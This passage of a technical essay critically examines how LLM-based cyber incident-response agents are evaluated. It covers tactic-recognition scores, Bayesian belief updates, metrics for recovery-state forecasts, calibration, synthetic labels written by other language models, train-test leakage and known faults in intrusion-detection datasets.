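| Reconnaissance | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.9 |
| Exfiltration | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.862 | 1.1 |
| Command and Control | 0.690 | 0.925 | 0.790 | 1.3 |
| Lateral Movement | 0.527 | 0.879 | 0.659 | 1.7 |
| Discovery | 0.333 | 0.765 | 0.464 | 2.3 |
| Privilege Escalation | 0.378 | 0.583 | 0.459 | 1.5 |

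Discovery means exploring the network from inside, and Privilege Escalation means gaining higher access rights on a machine. The model assigns both labels far too often, and two-thirds of its Discovery labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues don't give the number of incidents behind each row, and the Privilege Escalation figures could come from as few as 24, so the low scores are rather uncertain.

The high score for Execution may partly reflect how common the tactic is. If a tactic occurs in a share $\pi$ of incidents, a model that always predicts it has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. This is 0.89 when the share is 80%, and it reaches the published 0.955 at about 91%. The paper doesn't report the share, but Execution appears in four of the five most frequent groups of tactics in the test data. A tactic that occurs in most incidents also does little to distinguish them. The scores for Exfiltration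 and Reconnaissance are probably better evidence that the logs contain useful information.

Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data, which contains fewer examples of the poorly recognised tactics. If they are right, more examples would fix the problem. But the sensors may also be a cause. Three of the four datasets use Snort, which monitors network traffic, and an attacker who gains administrator rights on a machine may produce no unusual traffic. More training examples would not make up for activity that the sensor did not record. Comparing the Snort incidents with those from Wazuh, which also monitors events on the machines themselves, would help to show which explanation is right.

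These results matter for alert forecasts because alert pairs summarise the log and can't contain more information about the tactic than it does. If a model can't recognise Privilege Escalation from the full text, comparing alert pairs is unlikely to work better. The exception is an alert that arrives after a response, because the response works as a small experiment.

The agent in this paper names the tactics ten times and keeps those that appear in more than half of the answers, to make its guess more stable. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time. Gao and colleagues list wrong tactic guesses as a limitation, because their planner would then simulate the spread of the wrong attack.

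### Replaying the suspected attack

A replica of the network can produce the forecast instead of a language model. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) have the model name concrete attack steps and the machines they hit, such as a password-guessing attack on a particular server, and then run those steps in the replica. They compare the result with the real incident, checking the alerts, the machines affected, the access rights gained and the services changed. The model then receives the differences and revises its answer once.

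Each of the three attack scenarios had 20 predictions. In the scenario of medium difficulty, the share of predictions that included a privilege-escalation exploit rose from 15% (3 predictions) to 65% (13). In the easiest, the share that included a password attack on a file server rose from 25% to 55%. Most other steps changed by at most two predictions, and in the hardest scenario every step already appeared in all 20. The large gain for privilege escalation fits the idea that the sensors were the problem, since the replay reveals access rights that network alerts don't. However, the share that included the same exploit stayed at 75% in the easiest scenario.

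The revision could also have added false steps. The paper gives recall of 50% and 76% for the first two scenarios, which equal the averages of the per-step figures before revision. After revision, those averages are 60% and 87%. The accompanying precision figures (78.1% and 98.7%) therefore also appear to be from before the revision, and the paper gives none for after it.

A matching replay shows that the suspected attack could have caused the observed effects, but a different attack might have caused them too. Gao and colleagues don't replay alternatives to check.

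### Weighing rival attacks with Bayes' rule

Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that handles rivals explicitly. Hammar and Li (2025), in *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning and Belief Quantization*, keep a probability for each possible attack model and update it with Bayes' rule. If $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the belief in model $\theta$ and $h_t$ the history so far, the belief after the next observation is

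$$\rho_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \theta)\,\rho_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \theta')\,\rho_t(\theta')}.$$

With two candidates, the formula multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Five logs like the one in the worked example would raise the belief in Command and Control from 50% to only 57%, which would show that the agent was still uncertain. GPT-5.2, by contrast, returns a tactic without a probability. The formula also includes the action $a_t$, so an alert that disappears after someone unplugs the server can count as expected.

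Bayes' rule can't identify the real attack if the agent's list of candidates omits it, because a candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the logs contain. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the NotPetya attack of 2017 as an example. NotPetya was built to destroy data, but researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations acted on that mistake, which delayed effective responses.

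For such cases, Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs converge to the candidates that best fit the observations. But the candidate that best predicts the alerts may not lead to the best response, as NotPetya suggests. Beliefs also don't always converge. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) studied a learner that has two models, picks one at random according to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. Its beliefs may settle on one model or keep changing forever.

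More data can even make the inference worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regressions that assumed equally noisy data when the noise actually varied. As the sample grew, the posterior concentrated on worse and worse models. A similar mistake is easy to make with intrusion alerts, because they come in bursts. Suppose a rule is 6% more likely to fire under one tactic, and a single faulty program triggers it 150 times. Treating these alerts as independent multiplies the odds by $1.06^{150}$, which is more than 6,000, although the burst is one piece of evidence. Counting each burst once would avoid most of this error.

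### A score for identifying the attack

A score that fits the purpose would measure how often the true tactic ranks first, and after how many alerts. For $N$ test incidents with true tactics $\theta_i^*$, let $\rho_{i,n}$ be the agent's beliefs about incident $i$ after $n$ alerts. Then

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_\theta \rho_{i,n}(\theta) = \theta_i^*\right].$$

$A(0)$ is the score from the incident description alone, before any alerts, so comparing later scores with it shows how much the alerts add. Most incidents involve several tactics, so each candidate should be a group of tactics, such as "Initial Access, Execution, Collection, Exfiltration". In some trials, the evaluation should also remove the true group from the list and check whether the agent reports that no candidate fits.

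Gao and colleagues could run a rough version without new data by generating a forecast for each test log under every group of tactics, then counting how often the true group's forecast matches the log best. The full curve, $A(n)$, would also help to settle the dispute over the ablation. If it is still rising when a five-action incident ends, revision should be more valuable in longer incidents, as Gao and colleagues expect. If it is flat from the start, the alerts don't distinguish the tactics, and the agent needs different sensors.

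## How is a predicted state transition scored?

To forecast a state, Gao and colleagues give the model the current recovery state and an action, and ask for the next state. In their example, responders have already contained an attack on the server REDIS01, so the state is (1,0,0,0,0,0). The action is to copy the server's disk and memory and export its logs to protected storage. The paper doesn't give the answer, but it is presumably (1,0,1,0,0,0), since the action preserves evidence.

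Suppose the model answers (1,1,1,0,0,0) instead, reasoning that the exported logs also show how far the attack got. Five of the six entries are correct. The forecast scores 0.8 on F1 and 0 on exact match.

### Exact match and three versions of F1

Exact match is the share of forecasts in which all six entries are right. For $N$ transitions with correct next states $s'_i$ and forecasts $\hat{s}'_i$,

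$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{s}'_i = s'_i\right].$$

The F1 scores use counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each entry $j$. One can compute F1 for a single entry, pool the counts of all six entries, or average the six separate scores:

$$F_1^{(j)} = \frac{2TP_j}{2TP_j+FP_j+FN_j}, \qquad F_1^{\text{pooled}} = \frac{2\sum_j TP_j}{\sum_j (2TP_j+FP_j+FN_j)}, \qquad F_1^{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} F_1^{(j)}.$$

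Gao and colleagues tested their model on 17,600 held-out transitions from a dataset written largely by other language models. The last column of the table gives the scores of a no-change baseline, which copies the old state forward, on one six-step recovery in which each step completes one entry. These baseline scores are not from the paper.

| Score | Gao and colleagues' model | No-change baseline, six-step recovery |
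|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.98 | 0 |
| Pooled F1 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
| Per-entry average F1 | 0.982 | 0.69 |
| Contained | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| Assessed | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| Evidence preserved | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Attacker evicted | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Hardened | 0.954 | 0.67 |
| Restored | 0.953 | 0 |

Hardening and restoration have the lowest scores in both columns, partly because these entries are rarely true. In the six-step recovery, "hardened" is true after two of the steps and "contained" after all six, so the same number of errors lowers F1 about three times as much for "hardened". But the model's shortfall from a perfect score is 18 times as large for "hardened" as for "contained" (0.0459 against 0.0025), so hardening also seems harder for the model to predict.

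One possible cause is that the labels can't record partial completion. Hammar and colleagues define each entry as a degree between 0 and 1, and give the example of a traffic block that only partly isolates an attack, but the forecasts use only true or false. If an upgrade fixes one of two vulnerable servers, whoever writes the label has to decide whether the network counts as hardened, and a reasonable forecast can be scored as wrong because of that decision.

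### Baselines that ignore the action

The no-change baseline copies the old state as its prediction, so it never predicts that an action has an effect, but it still gets a pooled F1 of 0.83. Over the six steps, the correct next states contain 21 true entries ($1+2+\dots+6$) and the old states contain 15. Copying produces 15 true positives, six false negatives and no false positives, so F1 is $30/36$. Most of the credit comes from entries that were already true, which the model can read in its prompt.

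Exact match is a better guide here, but only when read alongside $u$, the share of transitions in which nothing changes. A baseline that always predicts no change has an exact match equal to $u$. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hammar and colleagues report $u$, but anyone could calculate it from the public dataset, CSLE-IncidentResponse-V1, by comparing the old state in each prompt with the answer. Some actions in these papers achieve nothing. In a seven-action recovery that Hammar and colleagues illustrate, one action is a malware scan that fails, so copying the old state would be right one time in seven.

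Without knowing $u$, one can still express the worst cases that an exact match of 0.98 allows in terms of $u$. If all the errors fell on transitions that change something, exact match on those transitions would be $1-0.02/(1-u)$, and if they all fell on transitions that change nothing, it would be $1-0.02/u$ on those.

| Share with no change | No-change baseline's exact match | Model's lowest possible exact match when something changes | Model's lowest possible exact match when nothing changes |
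|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The 2% row is the most worrying for an agent that relies on these forecasts to reject useless actions. The test contains so few useless actions that the model could predict every one of them wrongly and still score 0.98.

A slightly more complex baseline, which ignores the action and always marks the first false entry as true, would be much harder to beat because recovery usually runs in order from containment to restoration. It would predict every transition correctly in the six-step recovery. In the seven-action recovery it would be wrong only on the failed scan, for an exact match of 0.86 and a pooled F1 of 0.98. It would also be wrong on the REDIS01 example, where the action preserves evidence before anyone has assessed the attack. Its overall score would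 depend on how often the dataset departs from the usual order, and Gao and colleagues don't report this baseline either.

However, the real test set can't consist only of evenly sampled six-step recoveries. In those, "hardened" is true in a third of the labels, so an F1 of 0.954 over 17,600 transitions would mean about 540 errors in that entry alone. But an exact match of 0.98 means that only about 350 forecasts were wrong, or at most about 440 given rounding. "Hardened" must therefore be true less often, which suggests that the test set over-represents the early stages of recovery.

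The prompt may also make the task easier by including an explanation of the action. For REDIS01, the explanation is "Preserves evidence and provides the data needed for thorough eradication." A program could match such phrases to the six entries without any knowledge of security. Evaluators could check for this by deleting the explanations or attaching a false one. For example, they could describe a patch for a vulnerability that the server doesn't have as "hardens the system" and see whether the forecast marks the network as hardened. This matters when an agent is in use because the same model proposes the actions and writes their explanations.

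### Scoring only what changed

A fairer score leaves out the entries that were already true. Let $D_i$ be the set of entries that change in transition $i$ according to the label, and $\hat{D}_i$ the set that change according to the forecast. Then

$$\text{precision}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{D}_i \cap D_i|}{\sum_i |\hat{D}_i|}, \qquad \text{recall}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{D}_i \cap D_i|}{\sum_i |D_i|},$$

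and F1 follows as usual. The no-change baseline now has a recall of 0.

Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this score. If the model always copies the true entries correctly, as the prompt requires, then all its errors are in entries that were false. Restricting the score keeps those errors but removes the easy true positives. Six-step recoveries have 3.5 true entries for each newly true one, so the shortfall from a perfect score grows by a factor of 3.5, and a pooled F1 of 0.990 becomes about 0.966. Even if half of all transitions changed nothing, which would raise the factor to about 7, the score would still be good, at about 0.93.

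F1 on changed entries can still hide false claims of progress, so these need their own rate:

$$\text{false progress} = \frac{\text{unchanged transitions in which the forecast completes an entry}}{\text{all unchanged transitions}}.$$

Suppose 97 of 100 actions each complete one entry and three achieve nothing. The model predicts the 97 perfectly but marks an entry as complete after two of the other three. Exact match is 0.98 and F1 on changed entries is 0.99, but the rate of false progress is 67%.

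Research on text games has scored transitions that change the state separately from those that leave it unchanged. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 76,369 transitions from 31 games in which a program records the properties of every object. They tested GPT-4 on a sample with up to ten changing and ten unchanged transitions for each kind of action. With rules written by an expert, GPT-4 got 59.9% of the changing transitions right and 63.5% of the unchanged ones, though copying the old state would have got all the unchanged ones right.

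When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write only the differences between the states, its accuracy rose to 73.9% on unchanged transitions and fell to 51.6% on changing ones. The unweighted average of the two barely changed, from 61.7% to 62.8%. A single overall score would have hidden that the model missed more changes but predicted fewer that didn't occur.

They also separated the direct effects of an action from what the environment does next. If someone turns on a tap, the tap being on is a direct effect, and a cup in the sink filling with water is an environmental one. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of direct changes and 49.7% of environmental ones. In incident response, the attacker is a large part of the environment and may move to another server while the responders are copying a disk. GPT-4's errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.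 It handled most simple true-or-false properties well, which may help explain the high scores on recovery states, since those have only true-or-false entries.

Models newer than GPT-4 still have trouble predicting worlds that change by themselves. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with the exact result from a simulation engine. A forecast earns credit only if it names a field that changed and gives the correct new value. Changes that nobody's action caused also count. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.52 for changes up to their next decision, but only 0.14 to 0.16 when predicting what would happen under a plan they proposed.

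This part of the benchmark has only six cases, and Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on these worlds, so the scores can't be compared directly with 0.99. But the drop in scores from the next decision to a whole plan is relevant, because Gao and colleagues published scores only for single transitions, while their agent simulates whole recoveries.

### Setbacks

The rule that entries never turn back to false removes most of the possible transitions. Two states with six entries each can be paired in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ ways. Under the rule, each entry can stay false, become true or stay true, which leaves $3^6 = 729$ pairs.

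If an attacker returns with a stolen password after the responders have evicted them, the true state goes from (1,1,1,1,0,0) to (0,1,1,0,0,0). The best forecast the rule allows is no change, which has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0. If such setbacks made up 10% of real transitions, no model that followed the rule could have an exact match above 0.90. The published 0.98 does not reflect this limit, because the test labels follow the same rule and so include no setbacks.

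The rule also prevents later forecasts from reversing a wrong prediction that the attack is contained, whatever the new alerts show. If a forecast instead misses that the attack is contained, a later one can still mark it as contained, though this adds an extra action.

In their August 2026 paper on digital twins, Gao and colleagues partly remove this limitation. They also label each server as safe or compromised, and they use an attack graph (a map of the steps an attacker could take between servers) to let a safe server become compromised while responders work on another. Recovery still only requires all six entries for the server under repair to become one. They report no score for forecasts of how the attack spreads. One could test such forecasts by extending the score for changed entries to count changes in both directions, as Chen and colleagues do with their fields.

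### Several steps in a row

A model with an exact match of 0.98 on single steps is less reliable over a whole recovery. If errors are independent, its chance of predicting five steps correctly is $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$, and for ten steps it is 0.82. Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-4, which had 59.9% accuracy per step and would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps right.

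Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing incident will probably cause several mistakes and a simple one none. If accuracy averages 0.98 over five steps, the share of forecasts that are entirely right can range from 90%, when no two errors fall in the same incident, to 98%, when the same 2% of incidents go wrong at every step. Independent errors would give about 90.4%, which is close to the worst case.

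The test always supplies the correct previous state. Having to work from its own forecasts instead doesn't lower the model's chance of a flawless run, because until the first mistake its forecast is the correct state. It does affect what happens after a mistake, when the model has to continue from a state that may make little sense given the actions so far.

The assumption of 0.98 per step is more doubtful. In a simulated recovery, the model predicts the results of actions it has just generated, which may include more useless ones than the dataset does. Every full recovery must also pass through hardening and restoration, where F1 is lowest, while the test set seems to lean towards earlier stages. A single decision with three proposals, and three simulated six-step recoveries for each, requires 54 predictions. At 0.98 per step with independent errors, the chance that all 54 are right is 34%.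 Averaging over the simulations reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors the model makes every time.

A better test is to run the simulation for several steps and compare the outcome with the real environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this using a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment. An agent chose its actions in the simulation, and the researchers replayed them in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table shows the average ratio across seven agents.

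| Environment | One-step exact match | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

SciWorld is the closest match to the 0.98 for recovery states. Its ratio averages 0.91 but ranges from 0.70 to 1.07 depending on the agent. A ratio above 1 means the replayed actions did better than the agent did on its own, so the ratio isn't the share of correct simulations. TextWorld has a much lower exact match but about the same ratio, because exact match counts different wordings of the same scene as errors. Recovery states avoid this problem because each has only one correct form.

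The simulations also produced false successes. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task in the simulation, but only 69% when its actions were replayed. A forecast that marks a network as recovered too early is the same kind of error. *Qwen-AgentWorld* extends language world models to terminal output and responses from other software, which are closer to a responder's work than shopping pages. A similar replay test for incident response would still need a network to replay the actions in.

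### Which errors matter

Exact match and F1 treat all wrong entries alike, even when their consequences differ. If a forecast marks evidence as preserved when it is not, the next action may be to wipe the server, which would destroy the evidence. If a forecast marks evidence as not preserved when it is, responders copy the drive a second time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, measured the same problem in WebShop. They removed either the agent's target product or irrelevant products from descriptions of shop pages. Word-overlap F1 was 0.96 for the pages without the target and 0.80 for those without the irrelevant products, so the change that made the agent fail scored higher. Exact match was zero for both. A GPT-4o judge that compared only the content also preferred the version without the target.

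Their alternative is to compare what an agent would do next. They take the action that followed in a recorded run, and have a fixed language model compute its average log-probability per word fragment, once after the real state and once after the predicted one. The penalty is the absolute difference:

$$\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid s)\,\right|,$$

where $a^*$ is the recorded action, $s$ the real state and $\hat{s}$ the predicted one. It is small when the forecast leaves the next decision unchanged. The absolute value also penalises forecasts that make the recorded action look too attractive.

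Huang and colleagues then used this measure to further train the WebShop model from Li and colleagues' study. One-step exact match barely changed, rising from 79.05% to 79.19%. The share of an agent's real successes that survived the replay rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for one agent, but only from 0.730 to 0.740 for GPT-5. Exact match therefore did not reflect the large improvement for the weaker agent.

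The measure would be simple to apply to recovery states. Evaluators could generate the next action from the predicted state and again from the correct one, then count how often both actions serve the same stage of recovery. However, the recorded action may itself be poor, so a forecast could score well while leading to the same bad decision.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Even a perfect model can't always predict the outcome with certainty. In Hammar and colleagues' illustration, the malware scan finds nothing and a later search of the logs finds the malicious process. Nobody could have known this from the text of the two actions. If a scan has a 60% chance of success, any fixed answer about whether it completes the assessment will be right at most 60% of the time. A forecast of 0.6 reflects this uncertainty more accurately and is more useful.

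Gao and colleagues' August paper reports a few forecasts of this kind from repeated runs of the model. The published examples are beliefs about which of five servers are safe, not about the six recovery entries. For recovery states, the paper only reprints the F1 scores from February.

In the scenario Shellshock-4, the attacker compromises four servers and the fifth stays safe. The truth is (0,0,0,0,1), where 1 means safe, and the belief is (0.04, 0.08, 0.04, 0.10, 0.92). Binary cross-entropy is the logarithmic score from the section on alerts, here averaged over the five servers:

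$$-\frac{1}{5}\left(\ln 0.96 + \ln 0.92 + \ln 0.96 + \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.92\right) \approx 0.0708.$$

This agrees with the published figure. A belief of 0.5 for every server would score 0.693, and lower is better.

The scenario in which all five servers are compromised has a higher cross-entropy, 0.149. Gao and colleagues write that the beliefs put most of the probability on the true state, which is correct for each server separately but not for all five together. They assume that the servers are independent, so the predicted probability that all five are compromised is $0.90 \times 0.88 \times 0.90 \times 0.74 \times 0.90 \approx 0.47$, slightly lower than the probability that at least one is safe.

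In the remaining scenario, the attacker compromises three servers and only probes the other two. The model gives each of those two a 58% chance of being safe. If they are safe, the cross-entropy is 0.255, the worst of the three scenarios. A probe and a break-in probably look similar in the alerts, so the model's uncertainty may be justified.

To find out whether it is, one has to check calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases it gives a probability of 0.58, about 58% turn out to be true. Three scenarios with five servers each are far too few for this. The 17,600 test transitions would be enough. Evaluators could sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compute

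$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\left|\,\bar{y}_g - \bar{p}_g\,\right|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of forecasts in group $g$, $n$ the total, $\bar{p}_g$ the average probability and $\bar{y}_g$ the share that came true. If the model gave "hardened" an average probability of 0.95 in 200 cases and it was true in 160 of them, that group would be overconfident by 0.15. Entries that are already true should be left out, because the rule against setbacks makes them certain and they would make the calibration look better than it is. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that always stated the overall frequency would be calibrated and useless for choosing between actions.

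A small number of runs can also miss the true outcome entirely. If the model gives that outcome a 5% chance, three runs will all miss it 86% of the time, ten runs 60% of the time and 50 runs 8% of the time. As with the alerts, the cross-entropy is then infinite unless one adds imaginary runs. All the published beliefs are multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 runs, but Gao and colleagues don't give the number of runs.

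An estimated probability of zero also affects the planner, which draws possible network states from the belief before it simulates the attack. If every run marks an infected server as safe, the planner never starts a simulation with that server infected. More runs fix this only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. A fine-tuned model may make the same mistake 50 times out of 50, and then only a comparison with correct labels can reveal it.

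## Where do the correct answers come from?

Language models wrote nearly all the labels behind the recovery-state scores, but Hammar and colleagues chose the answers to 500 examples by hand. They attacked a virtual network of 64 hosts with scripts and recorded Snort's alerts. Their list has 22 attacker actions: five kinds of scan, password guessing against nine services, and eight exploits. They built the 500 examples from these recordings, each with an instruction and an answer. The instruction contains logs, the response actions taken so far and a task. The answer is either the true recovery state or the best next action, which the researchers chose using what they knew about the attack.

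Since 500 pairs are too few for fine-tuning, Hammar and colleagues showed them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI o3 and asked for more with a similar structure but different systems and attacks. The resulting dataset has 68,000 pairs, or about 135 synthetic pairs for each handmade one. Nobody carried out the actions in the synthetic pairs, so a label that marks the evidence as preserved is only a language model's prediction. The paper doesn't describe any human check of these labels.

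Readers can easily lose track of this origin. Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* describes the dataset as "68,000 historical incidents", and Hammar and colleagues write at one point that they trained the model on historical incident data.

### Agreement with a label that may be wrong

Gao and colleagues drew their 17,600 test transitions from this dataset. The test includes about 130 of the handmade pairs if they are spread evenly through the dataset, but none if they come first in the file, because Gao and colleagues trained on the first 50,000 pairs. Either way, the exact-match score of 0.98 almost entirely measures agreement with labels written by Gemini and o3.

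The forecasts' true accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong, which nobody has published. Suppose 10% are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then 0.88 if it has learned to repeat all these mistakes, or 0.92 if all its disagreements with the labels are corrections. The lower figure is more likely when the mistakes are systematic. For instance, if o3 marks a network as hardened after any patch, fine-tuning teaches the model to do the same. Experienced responders could check a random sample of 200 labels in a few days. If they found 20 wrong, the error rate for the whole dataset would probably lie between 7% and 15%.

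An experiment by Hammar and colleagues suggests that a model can score much higher by learning a dataset's conventions. Before fine-tuning, the model predicted the type of action with an F1 of 0.93 on 500 held-out incidents, but its action matched the dataset's only 16% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the F1 to 0.97 and the match rate to 89%. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps the model follow the style of the dataset's actions. Six true-or-false entries leave less room for differences in style, but the model can still learn conventions, such as whether exporting a server's logs also counts as assessing the attack.

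The alert forecasts may have the same problem. Gao and colleagues don't specify where the correct alerts come from, but they say the training for alerts follows the same practice as for states. If the alerts come from the same dataset, Gemini or o3, not an IDS, generated most of the "real" logs. A high F1 would then show that the model has learned to match Snort output made up by other language models. Scoring the testbed logs separately would show whether it also predicts the alerts Snort actually produces.

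### Near-copies in training and test data

In the REDIS01 example from the previous section, the action is to "Acquire full disk and memory images" of the server and export logs "to write-protected storage". Hammar and colleagues print a sample answer from their own fine-tuned model, for a different machine and incident, that also starts with acquiring full disk and memory images and ends with exporting logs to write-protected storage. The two actions differ only in the machine and the list of logs. A model that has seen the label for one version can copy it to the next.

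This is a form of leakage, in which a model's training data reveals answers to the test. Two examples aren't enough to show how common it is, but the way the dataset was built makes it likely. If each handmade pair led to 135 synthetic ones and the split was random, every test pair would have about 100 pairs derived from the same handmade one in the training data. One incident may also have several pairs, one for each step of the recovery, all with the same logs. With five pairs per incident, a random split would put at least one of the other four in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs.

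Gao and colleagues trained on the first 50,000 pairs and sampled the test set from the rest, so the split wasn't quite random. Few incidents appear in both the training and test sets if the file keeps each incident's pairs together, but most do if the pairs were shuffled first. They don't report a split by incident or by attack, either of which would be stricter.

| Way of splitting | Kept out of training | What a good score would show |
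|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | The test pairs themselves | The model can label more examples like those it has seen |
| By incident | Every step of the test incidents | It can handle a new incident of a familiar kind |
| By handmade example | Everything generated from the same testbed example | It doesn't depend on near-copies |
| By attack type | For example, all ransomware incidents | It can handle an unfamiliar kind of attack |
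| By author of the label | For example, everything o3 wrote | It hasn't just learned one model's conventions |

A random split is fine for checking that training worked, but the split by attack type is closer to what a deployed agent faces, because attackers regularly use vulnerabilities that no training example covers. If the dataset doesn't record which example each pair came from, evaluators can group pairs with similar wording and keep each group on one side of the split.

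Leakage is a common problem in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2022) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common pitfalls, including training on information that would not be available in practice. Every paper had at least three.

### The incidents used to test whole plans

Hammar and colleagues test finished plans on 25 incidents from four public datasets, plus five false alarms. Gao and colleagues use the same four datasets.

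| Dataset | Attacks | Source of the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | Malware, including ransomware | Recorded packets replayed through Snort |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Denial of service, web attacks, Heartbleed, SQL injection | Recorded packets replayed through Snort |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | Multi-stage attacks, from reconnaissance to privilege escalation | Original Wazuh alerts |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | SambaCry, Shellshock and other software exploits | Original Snort alerts |

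These incidents are much better evidence than the held-out pairs because the attacks really ran and no language model wrote the logs. However, they aren't all new to the fine-tuned model. Hammar and colleagues name three exploits for CSLE-IDS-2024 (SambaCry, Shellshock and CVE-2015-1427), and all three are also on the list of attacks used for the 500 handmade training pairs.

This overlap may have affected the results. Hammar and colleagues report that their method's recovery time was shorter than the best frontier model's by 26% on CSLE-IDS-2024, 7% on the AIT data and 1% on the CTU data. On CIC-IDS-2017, o3 was very slightly faster. So the method had a large lead only on the dataset with familiar attacks. But removing fine-tuning lengthened recovery by about 15 units on both the CSLE and the AIT data, so the training helped with other attacks too. With only about six incidents per dataset,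 neither pattern is very reliable.

None of the four datasets came with response plans. Hammar and colleagues explain that the original labels only separate harmless activity from attacks, so they wrote the reference plans themselves from each dataset's metadata, which includes the timeline, the attackers' and victims' addresses, and the method of attack. They assigned ATT&CK labels and then followed standard response procedures.

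Because of this metadata, the people who wrote the plans knew more about each attack than someone reading only the alerts would. But nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. For example, the plan for the ransomware incident ends with restoring data from a trusted backup, though the condensed incident description never mentions one. The plan also follows the ideal order already given in the agent's prompt.

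Actual responses don't always happen one step at a time, so a reference plan that lists steps in sequence can represent them badly. Hammar and colleagues describe the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service, one of the few incidents with a detailed public timeline. Containment took about eight hours, patching about five days and restoring services about a week, with different teams doing all three in parallel.

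### Different rules, different alerts

For the two replayed datasets, the alerts depend on Snort's rules as well as the packets. Hammar and colleagues used version 2.9.17.1 of the free community rule set. Another rule set would have produced a different log from the same traffic.

The invented ransomware log from the section on alerts shows how much the choice of rules can matter. The forecast there was a trojan alert, potentially bad traffic and an attempted denial of service. In the table, only the rules change, while the forecast and the packets stay the same.

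| Rule set | Alert pairs in the log | F1 of the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Trojan, bad traffic, protocol decode, unknown traffic | 0.57 |
| Without the rules for the trojan and unknown traffic | Bad traffic, protocol decode | 0.40 |
| With an extra rule that reports denial of service | All four original pairs and denial of service | 0.75 |

Each of these logs correctly records what a particular sensor would have reported, so an alert score applies only to the rule set that produced the log. A paper should name that rule set next to the score. Replaying the packets under several rule sets and reporting the range of scores would be better still.

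The real ransomware log is just as fragile, because the printed excerpt would contain only three vague alerts without rule 31033. Snort's settings also matter, because many rules apply only to traffic between the home network and the outside. If the settings give the wrong home addresses, those rules produce no alerts.

Replaying old traffic can also make an incident too easy, because a rule written after the attack became known may raise an alert that no responder could have seen at the time.

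### Faults in CIC-IDS-2017

CIC-IDS-2017 is one of the most popular datasets in the field. Hammar and colleagues count more than 5,500 papers that cite it, and say they use it partly because its popularity lets others compare results. The dataset also has well-documented faults. It contains recorded packets and a table of flows, which are summaries of individual connections, each labelled as harmless or as an attack. Hammar and colleagues generated their alerts by replaying the packets, so errors in the flow table don't affect the alerts.

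Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found many errors of this harmless kind. For example, the program that builds the flows ended a connection at the first closing packet and counted the remaining packets as a new connection. Fixing such problems meant rebuilding or relabelling more than 20% of the data. But they also found faults in how the attacks were run, which are present in the packets themselves. If an attack didn't work properly, Snort may raise different alerts than it would for a working attack, and the reference plan may include repairs for damage that never happened.

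*Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reported further errors in the attacks, flow features, labels and documentation. The documentation errors are the most worrying for response planning. Correcting the flow labels is enough for most users of the dataset, but Hammar and colleagues wrote their reference plans from the documented times and addresses. If the documentation omits a second infected machine, the plan will omit it too, and an agent that finds the machine in the logs and responds to it may lose points for an unnecessary action.

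*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports recurring weaknesses in several intrusion datasets, including wrong labels, unclear ground truth and a lack of variety. Replaying the traffic does not add variety, because a script that repeats an attack a thousand times triggers the same rules a thousand times. An alert forecaster tested on such traffic can score well after learning only a few patterns.

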